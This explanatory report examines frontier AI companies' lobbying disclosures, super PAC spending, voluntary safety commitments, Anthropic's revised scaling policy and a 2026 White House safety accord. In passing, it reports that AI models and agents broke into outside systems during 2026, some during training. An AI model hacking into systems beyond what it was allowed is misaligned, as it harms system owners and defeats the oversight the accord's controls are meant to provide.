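The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company that lobbies the federal government to report every quarter how much it spent, which bills and subjects it worked on, which parts of government it contacted and who its lobbyists were. Election law also requires super PACs to name their donors. These groups may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Disclosures under both laws show that the frontier companies' political spending has grown quickly since 2025, but they show much less about what the companies wanted in return.

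### What the lobbying reports show

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names seven lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It lists more than a dozen bills, including several on AI chip exports, such as the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, and others on military AI, children's online safety, AI's effect on jobs and the annual defence budget. Anthropic also lobbied on Pentagon purchasing and "supply chain risk", the label it was fighting in court, but did not report contacting the Pentagon.

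Catastrophic risk has no entry of its own in Anthropic's lobbying reports. It presumably falls under broad headings such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", which do not show whether the company wanted more oversight or less. The law does not require companies to state their position. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Meta tried to add legal immunity for the industry to a bill on children's online safety. A company would list such a bill in its lobbying report in the same way whether it wanted to pass, weaken or block it.

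OpenAI has disclosed less detail. In its entry on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, it described the subject of its lobbying as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and did not name a bill. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, linked OpenAI's spending in the previous quarter to copyright, data centres and state regulation.

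The larger companies also lobby on many things besides AI. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) listed AI regulation, chip exports and children's safety among Meta's subjects, and Axios (2025) listed online advertising and piracy among Google's. Companies report one total for the quarter without dividing it by subject, so Meta's figure doesn't show how much it spent on AI lobbying.

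Other industries lobby on AI too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, or 26 percent of the total, up from 11 percent in 2022. Some of them work against the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government reported.

### What they leave out

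The federal reports do not cover lobbying in the states, which have their own disclosure rules. OpenAI's federal totals therefore omit its work on the California and New York safety laws, where it claims particular success. The totals also exclude grants to think tanks and most advertising aimed at the public. Testimony at a hearing, public comments on a proposed rule and written answers to an official's questions do not count as lobbying contacts. In the executive branch, the law mostly covers contacts with senior officials and political appointees, so a company does not have to report briefings for the career staff who draft a rule.

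An employee also doesn't count as a lobbyist if they spend less than a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who works 600 hours in a quarter could spend 119 of them with members of Congress and not be listed as a lobbyist. Anthropic's report lists seven lobbyists but not Dario Amodei, although he is probably the company's most effective lobbyist.

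Issue One notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, says OpenAI collaborated with the White House on a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models. Quarterly totals of lobbying spending do not measure how much of the order came from OpenAI.

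### Spending by quarter

The table gives lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. Legilist, a website that collects official filings, lists Anthropic's expenses up to March 2026. The other figures come mainly from news reports on the filings, including Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Shopifreaks' *Anthropic spent $1.6M on lobbying in Q1 2026* (2026), and, for Meta's latest quarter, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI's figure for the second quarter of 2025 is an estimate based on the report in Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) that OpenAI's spending nearly doubled over the following year. A dash marks a quarter for which these sources give no separate figure.

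| Company | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | about 0.6 | 0.92 | — | 1.02 | 1.20 | — | Shopifreaks, Stan, Legis1, Revolving Door Project |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.97 | — | Legilist, Issue One |
| Google | — | 3.2 | 3.6 | — | 2.9 | 3.57 | — | Axios, Axios, Shopifreaks, Axios |
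| Microsoft | — | — | 2.0 | — | — | 2.69 | — | Axios, Axios |
| Meta | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | Axios, Axios, Axios, Shopifreaks, Stan, Gold |
| Nvidia | — | — | — | — | — | 1.25 | — | Issue One |

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, files lobbying reports through several subsidiaries (Fortune, 2026). Issue One's wider count put Alphabet's spending at $5.3 million in the second quarter of 2026.

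*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the nonprofit watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives only a combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026. The three companies spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may be counting the fees of outside lobbying firms separately. Its growth rates are still useful, but subtracting its total from the figures in the table would give unreliable results.

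Anthropic's lobbying spending rose more than fivefold in the five quarters to June 2026, and OpenAI's about doubled. Both started from very little, and Meta still spent nearly twice as much as the two combined. Lobbying is also cheap for companies of this size. Anthropic's $1.97 million was about 0.01% of its revenue in the following quarter.

Anthropic's campaign for safety laws does not account for all of the growth in its lobbying. Shopifreaks reports that the company's lobbying in early 2026 concentrated on military purchasing, supply-chain risk and acceptable uses of its models, while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would also have hired lobbyists for that dispute.

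The companies have also lobbied for permission to cooperate. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in an essay, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Either some companies wanted more than Amodei did or the request grew after his essay, but the public lobbying record doesn't show which.

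In the EU, by contrast, companies on the transparency register declare a yearly amount for lobbying, and the European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, including €10 million by Meta. Meta reported about $26 million in US lobbying spending for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their lobbying on both continents, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

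### Two networks of super PACs

Lobbyists try to persuade sitting legislators, while super PACs try to change who holds office or make legislators worry about losing their seats. The AI groups followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who wanted to regulate the industry, and supported friendly ones in both parties.

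The threat can work even on legislators whom the group never attacks. Suppose a super PAC has $10 million, enough to do serious damage in one race, and 50 members of Congress are undecided about a bill. It can't attack all 50, but none of them knows who will be next. If each would rather soften it than take the risk, the super PAC has weakened the bill without buying an advertisement.

Leading the Future, the larger AI network, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. They gave as individuals, so the network is not formally part of OpenAI. But Brockman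 is the company's second most prominent leader, and few legislators are likely to see his donations as unrelated to OpenAI.

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic itself has given $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected with the network. Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections.

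A donation from Anthropic can increase a group's election spending even on the condition that none of the donation is spent on elections. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half of it, $10 million, on elections. If Anthropic gives it another $20 million for other purposes only, the group can spend Anthropic's money on research and issue advertising and the original $20 million on elections. This doubles its election spending without breaking the condition. Earle reported that Public First Action gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting a candidate in New York, which would meet the condition only if the money came from other donors.

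Anthropic also has an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains that employees fund it voluntarily, up to $5,000 each a year. Federal law also caps its contributions to each candidate at $5,000 per election, so AnthroPAC matters much less than the super PACs.

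### The total of $180 million

The most quoted total comes from the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on money in politics, found that before the midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend money on elections without disclosing where it came from.

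Donors gave this amount, but the groups spent much less of it on candidates. Stan cites a tracker by the writer Molly White that put AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end. Those two figures and Anthropic's $40 million, which was not for elections, add up to about $139 million. State races, salaries, issue advertising and Public First's own reserves could plausibly account for the rest, but outsiders can't fully check this because some of the groups keep their donors secret.

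The total is therefore believable, but it combines money from opposing sides. It overstates spending on the campaign against regulation because it includes Anthropic's donations, which were meant to resist that campaign. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gave a higher figure in April, more than $190 million, but that figure covers the technology industry's leaders in general.

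### New York's 12th district

By Sledge's count from federal records, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, $21.3 million of it to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running for the Democratic nomination in the 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democrat almost always wins in November.

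Bores was an obvious target for Leading the Future because he had written the kind of state law it wanted Congress to override, and he could have voted on the override if elected. Defeating him would also have warned other state legislators that an AI safety bill could end their careers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Some of its advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that had worked for the immigration authorities, rather than his work on AI safety.

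Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. The two amounts add up to $23.1 million, more than Sledge's total. Earle put spending by groups linked to Anthropic at only $10 million. The three probably counted different groups or dates, but all their figures are extraordinarily large for a House primary.

In June, Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, came second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Bores lost even though his supporters in the AI networks outspent his opponents there by nearly two to one. Lasher had advantages of his own, including his past work for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8.1 million spent by the industry's opponents of regulation may have only replaced one likely vote for regulation with another.

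The attacks may have caused Bores's defeat, but they may also have made a little-known assemblyman famous and brought him Public First's money. Separating these effects would require not just the final result but also polls from before and after each wave of advertising, and some way to control for everything else in the campaign.

The contest also put OpenAI in an odd position, because the company had welcomed the final RAISE Act while its president, Brockman, was paying for attacks on one of the people who wrote it. OpenAI can fairly reply that Brockman's donations are his own, but a legislator deciding whether to propose a stricter bill would still notice them.

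### The November results

After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by a few days before the election. Observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI and its data centres had become. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two related super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election night.

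Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally of the closest races that Stan cites, but the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election. A Republican's defeat in a national swing against the party is little evidence of how voters felt about AI. The ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centres, though the measures did not cover the safety of frontier models.

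A high success rate would have been equally weak evidence that the spending worked. Suppose a super PAC supports 20 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and two in toss-up races. It should expect about 20 of the 22 to win, and could announce a success rate above 90 percent, even if its advertisements didn't change any votes.

But spending on safe seats makes sense if the aim is access. The winner would reach Congress without the money but may remember who helped. A super PAC could also lose every close race and still scare legislators away from taking up an AI bill. To detect this influence, researchers would have to compare how similar legislators voted before and after the money arrived. They cannot yet do this for the Congress elected in November, which has not met.

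### Money for regulation and money against it

Anthropic's supporters can argue that its spending is different in kind from Leading the Future's. A factory owner who pays for a campaign to limit pollution from every factory, including his own, is asking for a rule that would raise his costs, while an owner who pays to abolish the limit stands to profit. Polls have also found large majorities in favour of AI safety rules, so money for regulation should move Congress closer to what voters want. And because Leading the Future started first, one side would have had nearly all the money if Anthropic had stayed out. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that all the money was already on the side of no regulation, though the $15 million for Bores shows that he was exaggerating.

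The Campaign Legal Center objects to this kind of election spending regardless of who does it. It argues that when a few very rich companies and people pay for both sides of a debate, candidates listen to them and hear less from everyone else. Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, also objects to the companies' role in writing the rules, arguing in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that big business does not need to capture regulations when it is already their father.

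Candidates who are "for regulation" can support very different policies. One might want outside audits of frontier models, while another might want to ban recursive self-improvement, on which Anthropic's business plan depends. If Anthropic's money helps the first candidate and never the second, voters can still choose regulation, but the company has influenced which kinds they are offered.

The size of the donations does not show the motive, because a cynical company and a frightened one could both easily afford them. Anthropic's $40 million was about 0.24 percent of one quarter's revenue. The company would recover the money within a year if a law raised its sales by even 0.1 percent, and it could lose billions if a law delayed its models by a few months.

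The objection to the method seems right to us as a view of democracy. A voter has no more control over Amodei's money than over Brockman's, and good intentions do not change that. But the two kinds of spending are not equal as evidence about motives, because any company would oppose regulation to protect its profits. The Bores race is also relevant to motives, because the network Anthropic helps to fund spent more on Bores than on any other cause, even though Anthropic had reservations about the first version of his RAISE Act.

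## Voluntary commitments and whether companies keep them

A company that dislikes a bill can lobby against it, pay to defeat the politicians behind it, or voluntarily do part of what it would require so that fewer people see a need for a law. The frontier companies have made three large sets of safety promises to governments, none with a penalty for breaking them: at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

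### How a promise can head off a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the economics of self-regulation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much harm to prevent voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive because people have to organise, pay experts and persuade legislators, so they do it only if the law's added benefit would exceed the cost of the campaign.

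Suppose a law would prevent $60 million of harm and campaigning for it would cost the public $20 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If companies voluntarily prevent $41 million of that harm, the law would prevent only $19 million more, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public is $1 million better off than it would have been with the law. The companies avoid having to prevent the remaining $19 million of harm, which is often the most expensive to prevent.

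To stop the campaign, the companies have to benefit the public by at least as much as it would have gained from campaigning, which in the example is $60 million minus $20 million, or $40 million. Heading off a law can therefore leave everyone better off.

But the companies act only because they expect a law. If the campaign cost $55 million, they would need to prevent a little over $5 million of harm, and if it cost more than $60 million, they would not need to prevent any. Maxwell and his colleagues tested this part of the theory against American records of toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew.

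The cost of campaigning is fixed in the example, but a real company can raise it. If a super PAC makes legislators afraid to sponsor AI bills, the companies also have to do less voluntarily, and the public can end up worse off.

The public can also lose by overestimating what the companies have done. If people think the companies are preventing $41 million of harm and the true figure is $15 million, nobody campaigns, and the public is $25 million worse off than if it had campaigned. The companies may also keep their promise only until legislators lose interest. With catastrophic risk, one careless company could cause the disaster that all the others had worked to avoid.

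Voluntary action can also make legislation more likely. A company that already publishes a safety policy has less to lose from a law that requires one, and legislators can borrow from the policy when they write the law. This happened with California's SB 53, which made something Anthropic was already doing a legal requirement.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation for much longer than the AI industry. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which committed every member to codes of practice on safety and pollution. In the programme's first decade, the association relied on peer pressure to enforce the codes. It required no outside inspections and had no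 explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that factories had to report to the government, and found that members were improving more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) estimated that plants owned by members raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent relative to similar plants owned by non-members.

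This can happen because companies in an industry share a reputation. If customers and legislators cannot tell one chemical company from another, each member benefits from the programme's reputation whether or not it does what the programme requires, and the companies with the worst records to hide gain the most by joining. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

Frontier AI companies have a harder time hiding a broken promise because there are only a few of them, they are famous, and journalists watch them closely. But King and Lenox could do their study only because a 1986 law made factories report their toxic releases every year. Nobody collects comparable figures on how safely companies train AI models.

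### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

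The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order made some of the reporting compulsory that October. The commitments remained in place after President Trump rescinded the order and ended that requirement.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken from the commitments. They looked for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise.

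The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership may have helped, but these are also large companies that publish a lot about their models.

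The 16 companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average score of 17 percent across the commitment's three indicators. Eleven of them earned no points.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company could protect its weights very well and still score zero because it did not disclose its security measures. It would have a decent reason not to, since the details could help someone steal the weights. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they were complying. Some of the companies with zeros also had little to protect, because they mostly used models that other companies had built.

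The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues relied on what the companies wrote about themselves and excluded leaks and press reports. OpenAI came first in the study, which covers 2024, the year the company dissolved its Superalignment team. Fortune reported at the time that the team had never received the share of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

So the 53 percent measures publicly visible compliance and does not show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI, for example, hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, so that outsiders can see what the companies did because of it.

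The wording made the promises easier to keep. A company can show that it pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to "empower" a safety team. The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any the industry had released, including GPT-4, so read literally, it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

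### The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a more demanding promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four others signed later. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed them to assessing severe risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each company would decide in advance how much risk was too much, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By the Paris summit in February 2025, each would also publish a safety framework explaining these measures.

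Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. The basic idea is a conditional promise. If tests suggest that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must add stronger safeguards before releasing the model.

These promises have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached such a threshold, so it released the model with tighter security and extra filters against questions about weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Extra filters cost money and annoy some legitimate users. But neither company had to hold back a product for long, so these cases show only that the companies will keep a promise when the burden is moderate.

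Other companies did less. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft safety framework ready by the Paris deadline. It promised a final version by May 2025 and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. In August 2025, sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring its public promises.

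*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al.) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by late 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or specified when it would stop developing a model, although stopping was the companies' most important promise in Seoul.

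Part of the gap is excusable. An aircraft maker can state an acceptable rate of engine failure because it has data from decades of flights, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. A company could also behave better than its framework suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 assessed conduct as well as documents, and the results were no better. No company got above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control or a comparable disaster.

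The frameworks also let companies loosen their own commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if every framework has one, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for all of them.

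### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its competitors. In September 2023 it published the first of the frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. It made this promise unilaterally, regardless of what OpenAI or Google did.

The original 2023 promise made an exception for an emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was close to causing a catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger threshold without them. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

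On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy without the unilateral promise. It gave several reasons. The tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, so a model could be too capable for Anthropic to call safe but not clearly dangerous. The strongest safeguards, especially against theft by a foreign state, might be impossible for one company to build without government help. Anthropic had also expected its example to lead to common standards and then to laws, but the federal government had turned against regulation.

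Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The heads of all the companies make this race argument.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of which outside experts review. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading AI development and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

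Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, saw an early draft. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a fixed line, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

A second criticism is that Anthropic could already see in 2023 that a race was coming. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they knew that others would not stop. If the promise depended on competitors also slowing down, Anthropic should have said so when it was using the policy to distinguish itself from them. Its third reason suggests that the promise would soon have become hard to keep. A promise to pause constrains a company only when it would prefer to continue, and Anthropic dropped this one as that point approached.

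The change came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but it did nothing to settle the dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, because the promise to pause concerned training.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training a model by about six weeks, when many observers thought the company was in the lead. The delay fits the new policy fairly well, and it shows that a company can pause without having promised to. Whether a pause was promised matters most to legislators, who could in principle have relied on the old promise but cannot rely on Anthropic to make the same choice again.

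California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and a developer that doesn't can be fined. But the developer can legally weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The episode looks like a company calming the public with a promise and later withdrawing it. In 2024 Anthropic argued that California should let developers decide how to prevent catastrophes, and its own policy made that argument easier to accept. Seventeen months after the veto of SB 1047, Anthropic had removed the strongest part of that policy. But four months later Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing, which a company that only wanted to avoid a law would probably not have done.

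### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a meeting on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to machines smarter than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

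The document itself has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to four layers of control:

- They will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as deployment. The text names cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
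- They will "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- They will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who makes a separate assessment of whether the controls work.
- They will appoint an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

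The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Banks use a similar arrangement. One group runs the controls, a second checks them, an outsider checks both, and all three report to the board. The main advantage is that the board can learn of problems from several sources. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have learned of those warnings sooner.

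The weak point is that, under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, a developer might have a rule that a model must stop work after ten attempts to break into another system. If the model stops after the tenth attempt, the control has worked as intended and the developer passes, even though most people would want the model to stop after the first.

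TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. An evaluator who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards, publish an opinion and can lose their licences.

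Nobody announced any means of enforcement either, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it has the best tool for punishing a broken public promise. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. Still, an FTC case would be difficult because a court would have to decide what the accord means by "robust".

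### Who wanted to head off a law

The signatories and the administration read the accord differently. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Sacks as treating the job as done. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

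Maxwell and his colleagues model companies as using voluntary action to reduce the demand for a law. Here the White House had a clearer reason than the companies to use voluntary action this way. Voters were worried, AI agents had been breaking into other people's systems all summer, and Trump did not want to regulate. An accord let him respond without Congress, much as the 2023 commitments had let Biden. On the same day, Senator Cruz blocked Senator Warner's safety bill.

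The companies' motives are harder to judge as a group. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a beginning. Amodei and Altman proposed stricter limits two months later, which suggests they were not trying to persuade Congress that the accord was enough. Nvidia is more likely to have wanted to prevent legislation, since it sells chips to everyone in the race and would lose sales if the race slowed.

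The model does explain why the accord is so mild. The president opposed a federal law and the Senate talks had stalled, so the threat of one was low in September and the companies had little need to offer more. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a path to a self-regulation standard but thought it left important questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

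### The first deadlines

The accord contained no dates. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had asked the president's science and technology council to evaluate AI's risks, including the control of models. Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed the accord, sit on that council, so they will help assess the dangers of their own industry.

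On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

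The dates are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has named an auditor. The White House announced them a month after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The theory predicts this when a law becomes more likely, though the task force's timetable would also explain it.

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to check. This could help if the auditor gets a say in writing the standards. But the audit itself has no deadline, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline without having been audited.

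### The three sets of promises compared

A year before the accord, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and verifiable by the public.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 20 in the end | 6 |
| Precision | Eight broad subjects, some with specific steps | Each company sets its own limits on risk | Four layers of control, with each company setting its own standards |
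| Deadlines | None beyond a promise to start immediately | Framework due by February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added later |
| Outside checks on compliance | None | None required | An auditor, apparently of the company's choice |
| What the public sees | Reports on new models | The framework | A roadmap for technical safety controls, but apparently not the auditors' findings |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

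The accord is better than the 2023 commitments on verification inside the company. The 2023 commitments called for outsiders to test models, but not for anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. The accord also applies during training, when several of the 2026 break-ins happened, whereas most of the 2023 safety promises concerned the release of a finished model.

The accord is a step back for the public. The 2023 commitments called for public reports on new models, which Wang and colleagues could use to score the companies. The roadmaps due under the accord only have to show what a company plans to do. If the auditors' findings stay private, a researcher who repeats the scoring in 2028 may be unable to tell which companies kept their promises, and may have to give zeros to some that did.

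The accord is also narrower. None of its four layers deals with the theft of model weights, the subject on which companies scored worst in 2023. The text does not mention using AI to build better AI, which Amodei and Altman consider one of the greatest dangers. However, the list of risks is open-ended, so a company could include both in its controls.

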